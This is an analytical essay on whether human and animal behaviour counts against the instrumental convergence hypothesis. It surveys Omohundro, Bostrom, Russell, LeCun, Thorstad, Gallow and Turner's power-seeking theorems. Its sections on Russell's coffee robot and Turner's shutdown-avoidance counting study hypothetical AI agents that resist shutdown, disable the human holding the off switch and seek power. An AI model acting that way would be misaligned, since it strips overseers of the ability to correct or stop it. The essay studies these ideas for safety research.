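# Does human and animal behaviour count against instrumental convergence?

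## The hypothesis and the objection from human and animal behaviour

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with many different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. An agent is anything that chooses its actions for their expected effect on some goal, including people, many animals and some computer programs. It wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps with another goal. For example, a woman saving for a flight to see her sister wants the visit for its own sake and the money for the sake of the visit. If her sister moved in next door, the woman would still want to see her but would no longer have that reason to save.

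Her neighbour may care only about restoring old motorbikes, but he too wants money. Someone who knew neither of their final goals could still predict that both would accept a pay rise. Defenders of the hypothesis extend this kind of prediction from money to survival, knowledge, resources and power. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and control over other people is only one form of it.

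The hypothesis has drawn most attention in debates about artificial intelligence, because it suggests that a machine with a harmless goal could still do harm in pursuing it, for example by resisting shutdown or taking what belongs to others. One objection is that humans are the most intelligent creatures anyone has observed, yet most of them don't try to dominate the rest, and neither do some clever animals. According to this objection, if intelligence and a goal were enough to produce power-seeking, it should already have appeared in these humans and animals.

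### Omohundro's drives, Bostrom's thesis and Russell's coffee

The best-known early version of the argument is Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). It opens with a chess-playing robot that, unless its designers take care, will resist being shut down, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources. In the abstract, Omohundro claims that advanced systems will tend to model their own workings and improve themselves. They will tend to turn their goals into an explicit utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), approximate rational economic behaviour, and protect both the function and their measurements of it from tampering. They will also tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

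Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", by which he means tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His claim is therefore about defaults, which complicates any test on humans and animals. A person who shows no interest in power might be a counterexample, or upbringing, law or conscience might have counteracted the drive.

He explained the reasoning behind the list in a talk of March 2008, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and whatever the system is made of. His reasoning does not assume that the system feels fear or ambition. If a robot's goal is to win at chess, it has reason to improve its algorithm, because it would play better from then on. It has reason to guard its goal, because it would stop trying to win at chess if the goal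 changed. It also has reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't play while it is off. More matter, energy, space and time would help it too, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

Omohundro used human evidence himself. He cited the size of the human self-improvement industry, then about $8 billion, as a sign that self-improvement is hard to suppress. He also argued that economic competition and natural selection both push agents towards rational behaviour because rivals exploit irrationality, though this pressure removes only the irrationality that current rivals can exploit. If so, people and animals should already show part of the pattern, and it is fair for critics to check whether they do.

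Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the hypothesis its present name. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, better technology, and resources. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things. He expected the pattern to become clearer as intelligence increases, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. The inference from usefulness to pursuit needs its own support, because an agent may never pursue something that would be useful to it. The hypothesis has at least three versions, which differ in strength according to how much of this inference one accepts.

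He attached conditions that summaries of his work often omit. Acquiring knowledge can take more effort than the knowledge is worth. An agent may do better to leave resources alone if it cannot easily gather them, cannot turn them into something useful, or has competitors of similar strength. All of these conditions are fairly common in ordinary human life.

Bostrom's remarks about human beings offer mixed evidence on convergence. People usually seek far more resources than their biological needs require, which looks like convergence, but he attributed much of this to social concerns such as status, mates and influence. People cling to life, but survival is usually one of their final goals, so this shows little about instrumental reasoning. People also often seem content to let their final goals drift, whereas the thesis implies that they would resist. His clearest human example of a convergent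 instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Almost everyone has reason to do it whatever they want from life, but nobody feels a drive to do it. He used the example to warn readers against the word "drive", which suggests a psychological pull. The example also bears on what a critic should look for in people, since they may pursue a convergent instrumental goal as a routine chore, without any strong desire for it.

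Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the most famous short version of the argument in a Vanity Fair interview. He said that a robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". The robot therefore has a reason to stay in working order even without an intrinsic motive to survive, meaning a desire built in by evolution or training that doesn't depend on reasoning about its usefulness. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, shortened the chess robot example in the same way and reported that his nine-year-old nephew followed it easily, although adults in his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to object.

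### The objection in its authors' words

The psychologist Steven Pinker presented the objection to a general audience in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). *We're told to fear robots* (Pinker, 2018), a magazine adaptation of the passage, argues that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Pinker describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal comes from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that the two come together in humans because natural selection is competitive and gave a reasoning primate goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. A designed intelligence, he says, could just as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, intelligent creatures that barbecue themselves for hungry humans. He concludes that no law makes intelligent agents turn into "ruthless conquistadors".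 In an earlier passage, reprinted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he complained of a "parochial alpha-male psychology" in such fears.

Bostrom and Pinker agree on much of this. Bostrom's paper begins with a warning against reading human motives into machines, and it defends a companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Pinker's shmoos illustrate that thesis well, but he differs from Bostrom in thinking that the point settles the matter. Bostrom is worried about agents that have no final goal of dominating anyone but arrive at something like it as a means, so showing that intelligence doesn't supply the final goal doesn't address his worry.

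Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, extended the objection to animals in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American. They argue that intelligence no more generates a drive to dominate than horns do. In the study of animal behaviour, dominance generally means priority over others in one's group in access to food, mates or decisions, won by force, threat or rank. Zador and LeCun say that people came to equate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors achieve it. If we had descended from orangutans or elephants, they argue, we might see no link. They suggest that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence, and add, without giving figures, that the people who seek positions of power "are rarely the smartest among us".

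LeCun later made human behaviour central to his argument. He told the Financial Times that fears of AI dominance are mistaken because the link between intelligence and a desire to dominate is "not even true for humans". If it were, he said, Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful. (Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character* relays the interview from a press report.) In a social media post covered in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun wrote that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence" and varies from person to person. He argued that humans would remain in charge of smarter machines, much as a leader stays in charge of brilliant staff who don't want the top job. Futurism quotes him as saying that evolution gave humans, as a hierarchical social species, "hardwired drives for dominance or submission", while the designers of AI assistants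 will choose which drives to build in.

Pinker and LeCun make different claims about people. Pinker grants that humans dominate rivals and hoard resources, but he attributes this to evolution. If he is right, the human record of conquest gives instrumental convergence little support, because an intrinsic motive is enough to explain it. That would only remove evidence for the hypothesis. LeCun claims that the cleverest people don't much want to dominate. If true, this would be evidence against the hypothesis, because it would show highly capable agents with many different goals not using a supposedly useful means. LeCun's version is therefore the stronger objection, but it depends on facts about people and animals that need checking.

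### The exchange of 2019

LeCun posted the Scientific American article on Facebook, and the argument that followed is the closest the two sides have come to debating directly. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019), reproduces it. An early commenter, Elliot Olds, complained that LeCun had never addressed the instrumental argument, which is that AI may seek power because power helps with almost any goal, whether or not anyone builds in a desire for power.

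Russell then restated the coffee case as a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The agent's only reward is 1 for fetching coffee. A human may switch the agent off before the coffee arrives, with a probability *p* that can be as small as one likes. The agent also has a button that switches off the human. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Russell stressed that this result doesn't require the agent to have hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

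Zador replied that nobody had shown pressing the button to be the best plan in the real world, where attacking humans is risky because they retaliate and might build protector robots. By the same arithmetic, if pressing the button carries a chance *r* that somebody stops the robot, its expected reward is 1 − *r*, so pressing is the better plan only when *r* is smaller than *p*. Russell answered, correctly, that Zador had changed the problem and that the solution stands in the model as defined. The toy case shows that the goal of fetching coffee can by itself give the robot a reason to disable the human. It can't show how often that reason outweighs the risks, which may be high nearly all the time for a creature with strong neighbours.

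LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He gave five replies. First, the robot's interest in self-preservation ends once it has delivered the coffee. Second, competent designers would put safeguard terms in the objective. Third, they would keep a way to add more when something unforeseen went wrong. Fourth, any machine remains open to physical attack. Fifth, a second machine specialised in neutralising the first would beat it, given similar computing resources.

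LeCun's reply about the delivered coffee is the only one that addresses the incentive itself, and in it he concedes that the incentive exists while the task lasts. Bostrom had already described an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips and which keeps gathering resources to check its count, as long as it gives up nothing that matters by checking. LeCun's other replies are about whether people would prevent the harm, and Russell thought them too confident. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, Russell took this as proof of his own point, since a capable company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system and found out afterwards.

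Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can handle misaligned objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. This summary fits most of the thread, but it omits the one comment that set animal behaviour directly against instrumental convergence. LeCun had written that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and asked how else one could explain the lack of domination in non-social animals such as orangutans. He accepted that instrumental reasons exist, but used an animal to argue that they are weak. This objection is much better than the one about horns, but nobody in the thread addressed it.

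LeCun's view has changed little. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he describes future AI systems as a staff of research assistants and says that "we will still be their boss". Forlini (2026) reports his position in the title of her article: *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun attributes this year's incidents with rogue AI agents to leaky sandboxes, the enclosures meant to confine them.

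To judge the objection, we first need to identify which version of the hypothesis it targets and what the formal arguments establish about that version. We then need to find out how far people seek power and resources, whether more intelligent people seek more, what people do when they have a real chance of taking power, and how animals behave. Finally, we can ask whether these findings carry over to artificial agents, how much they should change our confidence in the hypothesis, and whether the behaviour of actual AI systems is consistent with them.

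## Deciding which version of the hypothesis is being tested

In his one-sentence formal statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom describes what would help an agent, then uses the word "implying" to draw a conclusion about what many agents are likely to do.

His wording also shifts within the paper. Shortly before the formal statement, he says that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to pursue some of these goals. In the conclusion, he says that an agent that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi has reason, in many situations, to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself. Human behaviour provides many counterexamples to the strongest of these claims but hardly any to the weakest.

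### Why usefulness doesn't guarantee pursuit

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's sentence into two claims and adds a stronger one. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad argues that the fear of an AI takeover depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because Goal Pursuit doesn't specify how much power an agent would seek.

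He explains the gap with an example about money. Money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes compromises these values, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain. Goal Realization concerns one goal at a time, whereas a person has several and won't sacrifice all the others for one.

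Thorstad's bank robbery example is compatible with people converging on money, and it fits Goal Pursuit. He also says that he very much hopes to receive his monthly pay, so he pursues money as most people do, in ways that his other values allow. The example casts doubt only on the idea that agents will pursue a useful thing however much this harms others.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow draws a similar distinction between the claim that power, technology and resources would be valuable for an agent to have and the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and might fail anyway.

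Thorstad and Gallow hold back for different reasons. Thorstad assumes that he would get away with the robbery, so only his other values stop him. Gallow mentions only the time it would take to get rich and the risk of failure. If wealth became quick and safe to acquire, Gallow's reasons would disappear but Thorstad's would remain. Someone who observed only that neither man was rich couldn't tell which kind of reason each had, and the same problem affects most observations of people who don't seek power.

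Gallow's claim about pursuit also concerns what is rational, while Thorstad's Goal Pursuit concerns what agents are likely to do. If a man never gets round to joining a good pension scheme, that is some evidence against Goal Pursuit but none against Gallow's claim, because he may be failing to do what his own goals give him reason to do.

### What each version predicts about people

All three versions are about a wide range of goals or agents, so one person's behaviour cannot refute any of them. The observations in the table are patterns across many people.

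| Version | Behaviour it predicts | Observation that would refute it | Observation that would leave it untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | No particular behaviour. People who come into money, health or influence by luck should get further with whatever they want | People with varied aims get no further with them after such luck | Most people turn down chances of more money or power |
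| Goal Pursuit | People with very different final goals work for the same means, such as income, skills and useful contacts | People with different goals have hardly any means in common, or regularly refuse useful ones that are cheap, safe and harmless to others | People want a salary but wouldn't rob a bank for more |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | People with many different goals seek permanent control over everyone else when they have a realistic chance of it | Most people with such a chance decline it, or give power back when they could have kept it | People who have no such chance don't try |

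Goal Realization is about what would help people achieve their goals, so findings about what they want can't count against it. It is also the least disputed version. Gallow finds it plausible for some of the means on Bostrom's list, and LeCun accepted in the 2019 exchange that instrumental reasons exist.

Goal Pursuit is harder to test than the table suggests, because we can't tell people's motives from their behaviour alone. A man who hoards money because he loves having it is pursuing money, but not as a means, so his case doesn't support the reasoning that is supposed to carry over to other kinds of agent. One way to tell the motives apart is to see what happens when the means stops being useful, as the air fare would once the sister had moved in next door. If people kept chasing money or rank long after it stopped helping them get anything else, an intrinsic motive would be the better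 explanation.

Nobody can test Catastrophic Goal Pursuit on people exactly as Thorstad words it, since a human conqueror would leave at least one human in charge. The nearest equivalent is a person or small group taking permanent control of everyone else. Thorstad thinks very few people want this, partly because they expect to fail and partly because most normal people find the prospect unappealing, though he offers no measurements. Even if he is right about how few want it, an expectation of failure would disappear in an agent strong enough to succeed, whereas a dislike of ruling might not. Ordinary people can't help us choose between these explanations because almost none of them ever has the opportunity to take control, so the people who have had it are far more informative.

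### Four choices that the wording leaves open

Each version can still mean several things, depending on whether it states a tendency or a universal law, which agents it covers, what counts as power, and whether the agent's goal has a limit.

A single counterexample would refute a universal version of the hypothesis, and counterexamples are easy to invent. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, which hoarding resources would only delay. He adds that cases like this don't count against Bostrom's thesis, which says only that agents are *likely* to pursue such means.

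"Likely" also needs a definition. In its weakest sense, Gallow counts an act as convergent if an agent with random desires would choose it more often than an even split between the options would suggest, which means more than 25% of the time when there are four. If 30% of people choose the one career out of four that leads to power, that career passes this test. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, starts from the stricter idea that a rational agent with randomly generated final goals is more likely than not to pursue the means. 30% isn't enough to meet that standard. The finding that most people don't seek power would therefore count against the stricter tendency and might be consistent with the weaker one. Gallow illustrates how weak the weaker one is with the example of being asked to pick a number up to a billion. He is more likely to say 500,000,000 than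 456,034, because people like round numbers, but he isn't at all likely to say 500,000,000.

Omohundro states his claim as both a law and a tendency. He calls the drives he describes "universal" and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", but he allows that something may counteract them. A defender of the claim could use that exception to explain away every unambitious person. The claim becomes testable if the defender says in advance which force holds people back and predicts more power-seeking wherever that force is weak.

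The hypothesis may also apply only to highly capable agents. Bostrom is mainly concerned with superintelligence. He warns that a machine with no social rivals might still seek more than modest resources, even though people gather much of their wealth for social reasons. He argues that better technology would make resources more useful to an agent and far easier to collect.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes the related point that AIs that can't be confident of defeating humanity have less motive to fight when they could cooperate. To use invented numbers, suppose that cooperation is worth 60 to an agent, victory 100 and defeat nothing. Fighting then has a higher expected value than cooperating only if the chance of victory is above 60%. One person fighting the rest of humanity would have a far lower chance than that, so we should expect ordinary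 people to behave peacefully even if Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true of much stronger agents. Tarsney likewise concludes that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

Gallow is wary of this kind of reasoning. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would pursue more because its costs would be lower. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so a claim about its costs is a claim about its desires, which are supposed to be unknown. The warning is fair, but I think it goes too far. An agent that can gather in an hour what takes a person a lifetime has much more time left for other things, which helps with most goals.

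Capability in this sense includes opportunity as well as intelligence. Einstein, LeCun's example, was brilliant but had no realistic prospect of ruling the world. His life may be evidence about whether intelligence brings ambition, but it is little evidence about how people behave when they could gain control. If defenders of the hypothesis limit it to capable agents and excuse ordinary people as too weak to be a fair test, they also have to accept people who had great power as a much fairer one.

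Which version is being tested also depends heavily on what "power" means. Gallow points out that if power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Some mathematical work defines power as having more options. More options are usually welcome, but they take longer to choose between, and having more than other people can cause resentment. Neither definition includes control over other people. A nurse who learns Spanish in the evenings gains options and takes nothing from her colleagues. Thorstad makes the same point about agents that put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, since the goal might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

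Pinker and LeCun mainly argue about domination. They could be right that most people have no wish to dominate others, even if those people collect money, skills and allies for many different purposes. Gaining the means to a goal can involve gaining power over others when somebody else holds what an agent needs or could interfere with its plans, as the human with access to the off switch could in Russell's coffee example. Evidence about people's wish to control others therefore bears most directly on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and evidence about savings or education on Goal Pursuit.

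Finally, how much an agent gathers depends partly on whether its goal is bounded, that is, whether the agent can finish it. A person who wants to visit her sister once needs only one air fare, while a person who wants to cure as many patients as possible can always use more money. Even a bounded goal can lead to endless acquisition if the agent gives up nothing by acquiring more, as in Bostrom's example of making 32 paperclips. He also describes an agent that cares only about one small region of space. It could still use resources from elsewhere to defend that region or work out how to use it better, and it might keep expanding as it had to give up less and less to do so.

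For people, earning more usually takes time they could spend with friends or asleep. Someone who stops working overtime once she can pay for her trip is doing what Goal Pursuit predicts. Her decision would be a problem only for a version that predicts people will keep acquiring more, whatever their goal and whatever they have to give up.

### Two common errors

Critics often refute the strongest version and conclude that the whole hypothesis has failed. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, summarises Omohundro as holding that for goal-seeking systems the goals "will always justify the means". The summary has some basis, since Omohundro did say that a chess robot's goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts, but it turns a tendency that designers can counteract into a rule without exceptions. Pinker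 does something similar when he says that no law makes intelligent agents into conquistadors. He may well be right, but Goal Pursuit doesn't require such a law. Thorstad is more careful, claiming only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Defenders make the opposite error when they argue for the weakest version and then claim the strongest. Thorstad quotes several recent statements of instrumental convergence that say only that certain subgoals are useful for many final goals, which is Goal Realization. Gallow finds the same error in uses of the phrase "will be incentivised", which can mean either that an agent would benefit from having something or that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it. People often argue that the agent would benefit and then predict that it will pursue the thing. The same mistake about humans would be to show that nearly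 everyone has a use for money and conclude that nearly everyone would seize power if they could.

A defender can legitimately get from a weak version to a strong one by adding premises. Tarsney sets out two that the argument for catastrophic AI risk needs. One is that developers would find it hard to be confident, before releasing a new agent, that they had trained the tendency out of it. The other is that an agent with superhuman abilities and a desire for power would be catastrophically dangerous. Thorstad replies that slightly faulty goals wouldn't be enough for catastrophe. A system that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't follow that it would disempower humanity to get people to drink more of it. It would also have to care far too little about the harm. Most people do care about harm to others, which is one reason their restraint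 may be weak evidence of how an agent that doesn't care would behave.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defends a version that includes several of these limits. It concerns systems that plan, understand what power would do for them, and have objectives that conflict with what people want. He argues that the power-seeking that humans display "when getting power is easy" is quite compatible with instrumental convergence. But a hypothesis that makes exceptions for difficulty, conscience, weakness and modest goals is compatible with almost anything people do. Human behaviour would support it only if people sought power, when it is easy to get, more often than we would expect if the hypothesis were false.

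## Checking what the formal arguments prove

If the hypothesis is true, how much power-seeking we should expect from people depends on how strong the argument for it is. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for it informally, and several researchers have since tried to prove parts of it mathematically. If one of them had proved that nearly any capable agent will seek power, the unambitious lives of most people would need a special explanation.

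Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which they wrote partly in response to the argument between LeCun, Zador and Russell. They wanted to know whether power-seeking follows from the structure of an agent's situation, or whether people expect it only because they project human instincts onto machines.

### States, rewards and a measure of power

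Turner and colleagues use the same kind of model as Russell's coffee example, a Markov decision process, but they don't fix the rewards. The model has finitely many states, and chance can affect which state an action leads to. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function gives each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives whenever it is in that state.

The discount rate, γ (gamma), sets the weight given to later rewards. It lies between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *t*. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, and as γ approaches 1 the long-run average reward matters most. An optimal policy maximises the total discounted reward. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

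They measure power by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for state *s*, and V(*s*) is the greatest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The fraction in front converts the total into something like a reward per step. Without it, the result would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

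Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a state it can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can choose which of two states to stay in forever, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4. In this sense, an action is power-seeking if it leads, on average, to states with more power than the alternative does.

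These figures depend on which reward functions are averaged. If we knew that an agent wanted only to be off, shutdown would be its most powerful state. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by taking any set of rewards and considering every permutation, or way of assigning those rewards to the states. They count a claim as true for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many permutations favour it as oppose it.

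"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a theorem about two actions that lead to separate regions of an environment. Suppose the options in the larger region include a copy of those in the smaller one, meaning that swapping the names of some states would turn every path through the smaller region into a path through the larger. Then going to the larger region gives the agent more power for most reward functions, and it is also optimal for most of them.

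The proof pairs permutations of the rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes the smaller region the better choice, swapping the rewards of its states with those of their counterparts in the larger region makes the larger region the better choice. Each permutation that favours the smaller region is therefore paired with one that favours the larger, so at least as many permutations favour the larger region as the smaller.

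A related result applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For most reward functions, such an agent avoids any particular end state if it can reach several others. Models often represent shutdown as a single end state, so the result implies that these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, moving into a ghost leads straight to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's own scoring.

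### A case with four end states

In a small example of this counting, an agent can either shut down, which is one end state, or enter a room that leads to three others, A, B and C. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states, one to each. Shutting down is best only when its reward is 4, which happens in six of the 24 arrangements because there are six ways to assign 1, 2 and 3 to A, B and C. In the other 18, A, B or C has the 4, so the agent does better by entering the room.

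This count ignores the extra step through the room. Suppose the room gives no reward and γ is 0.6. If shutdown gives 3 and A gives 4, the delay reduces the value of A to 2.4, so the agent shuts down. With this discounting, the room is better in only 12 of the 24 arrangements. If γ is above 0.75, the delay reduces the rewards too little to change any choice, and the count returns to 18. The result therefore depends partly on patience, which varies a good deal among people.

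The count of 18 out of 24 also has little to do with shutdown itself. The 4 is on A in only six arrangements, so the agent avoids A just as often as shutdown. If A were "ruling the world", the same count would show that most reward functions favour not ruling the world. A defender would answer that ruling the world is more like a room than an end state, because a ruler can go on to bring about many different outcomes. That seems right, but it relies on knowing what rulers can do, and the theorem applies only after someone has specified which states can lead to which.

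The option that gives more power is not always the better one. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which going north keeps three end states open and going north-east keeps only two of the three. North gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but north-east is the better move with probability 2/3, because north is a detour to the two end states that both routes reach. Similarly, a student who is certain that she wants to be a vet only loses time by taking a broader degree first, even if it would open many other careers to her. If she goes straight to veterinary school, we might wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about useful means.

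The measure can also credit an agent with options it would never find. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They offer a second version of the measure, based on the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, an agent could in principle reach five end states, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 3/4 if it doesn't know those actions and 5/6 if it does. This fits Bostrom's expectation that convergence becomes clearer as intelligence increases. It also gives some reason to doubt that people, who overlook many of their options, behave much like optimal policies.

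Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their results cover optimal policies in finite models where the agent can see what state it is in, but real tasks often hide information and trained systems are rarely optimal. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

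### Whether avoiding shutdown leads to taking control

Thorstad raises three objections to using the theorem in an argument for AI catastrophe. One, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorem supports a different premise from the one in dispute. The argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad thinks the theorem at most supports the claim that an agent already pursuing such a goal would resist people's attempts to switch it off. That would explain why we couldn't easily stop such an agent, but not why it would pursue the goal in the first place.

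Thorstad is a little ungenerous here. The count covers harmless goals as well as catastrophic ones, so if it were evidence about real agents, it would give some support to Goal Pursuit, at least for survival. But he is right that it doesn't show that catastrophe would follow. The model contains no people, so an agent that enters the room takes nothing from anyone. A defender has to add people to the model and show that disempowering them is the agent's best way to stay running. He accepts that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering people as necessary to prevent shutdown.

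Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't defer to one another. This describes most human politics and a dispute over an off switch, but the theorem doesn't cover either case.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also questions the threat's durability, meaning whether the danger would survive an attempt to fix it. He suggests replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

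We can rework the small case in the same way by replacing shutdown with nine harmless end states and leaving A, B and C unchanged behind the room. The highest reward is equally likely to be on any of the twelve end states, so the agent now chooses a harmless one three times in four. Before the change, it chose shutdown, the only harmless option, one time in four.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with an awkward choice. If they accept the result, they must also accept that designers could remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are much the same and value them alike, they give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. He has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he thinks defenders can't make it and keep their argument.

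The reply is still the defender's best option, and its drawbacks are smaller than Thorstad suggests. If the agent values all nine states equally, they share a single reward, which again has a one in four chance of being the highest of the four. The defender then needs a reason, other than the number of states in a diagram, to treat A, B and C as different from one another. For goals about the outside world, a plausible reason is that a machine that is running and free to act can change the world in far more ways than one that is off or in Dreamland. More of these goals therefore give it a reason to stay active, as fetching coffee does for Russell's robot.

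This makes the argument depend on what agents' goals are about. An agent that cared only about its own internal states might do as well in Dreamland as anywhere. Thorstad also stipulates that nothing that happens in Dreamland affects the world outside it. A real machine would need electricity to count sheep, and it might have reason to protect the supply. His example still shows that the number of end states proves very little until we know how an agent would value them, but it doesn't show that the danger would be easy to remove in practice.

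### Whether the agent could easily have had other goals

Thorstad's remaining objection, motivational inertness, is the most important for judging people. An agent acts on the values it has, even if most permutations of them would favour something else. In the small case, an agent with the 4 on shutdown will shut down, regardless of the other 18 arrangements. Those arrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

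He gives a human example in which he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had those values, even with different parents and a different upbringing. He then adds blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. This is the same count as in the shutdown case, but it doesn't show that three in four people are inclined to commit such crimes.

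The example works because we know a lot about how people acquire their values. Where we know less, counting permutations is more reasonable as a first guess. Turner and colleagues say it is meant for cases where we have no other information. They add that designers do have other information, since they usually try to specify good rewards, but that rewards that don't encourage bad power-seeking may be hard to find.

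In practice, training errors tend to produce goals somewhere between the intended one and a random one. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Its goal was bad but closely related to the task. He expects a superintelligent agent to learn enough about morality to conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. This step is weaker than the rest of his argument, because an AI may know very well what we want and still not do it, as Turner (2022) pointed out in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. Thorstad treats old ladies decently because he cares about them as well as because he knows that robbery is wrong.

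The theorem implies nothing about how people behave until somebody adds a claim about how people come by their goals. It is compatible with a population of unambitious people and with a population of tyrants. The objection from human behaviour therefore can't count against the theorem itself, but human behaviour can test the claims that defenders add to it.

### What random desires would produce

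Gallow grants the premise that Thorstad questions and asks what would follow if an agent's desires were random. The desires of his imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, give each possible world a number for how well it would satisfy her. The number we expect is the same for every world and is equally likely to be too high or too low. Learning how much she likes one world gives us no information about the others. Gallow also lets Sia care about what she does, not just the result. She might prefer not to interrupt her calculation of pi to take over the world, even if taking over would give her more digits later.

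In a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. For example, if she could either carry on or be destroyed, and had no later choices to make, she would be as likely to prefer destruction as survival. With three or more acts, she can be more likely to prefer some than others, but Gallow finds only three general biases, and none of them is towards survival, resources or power as such.

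Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. If she knows which world an act would produce, that world may be one she loves or one she hates. The value of an act that could produce many worlds is an average over the good and the bad ones, so it is less often the best option. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, she has about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of choosing each of three acts. He doubts that this bias favours the items on Bostrom's list, because Sia can't easily predict what she would do after enhancing her own intelligence.

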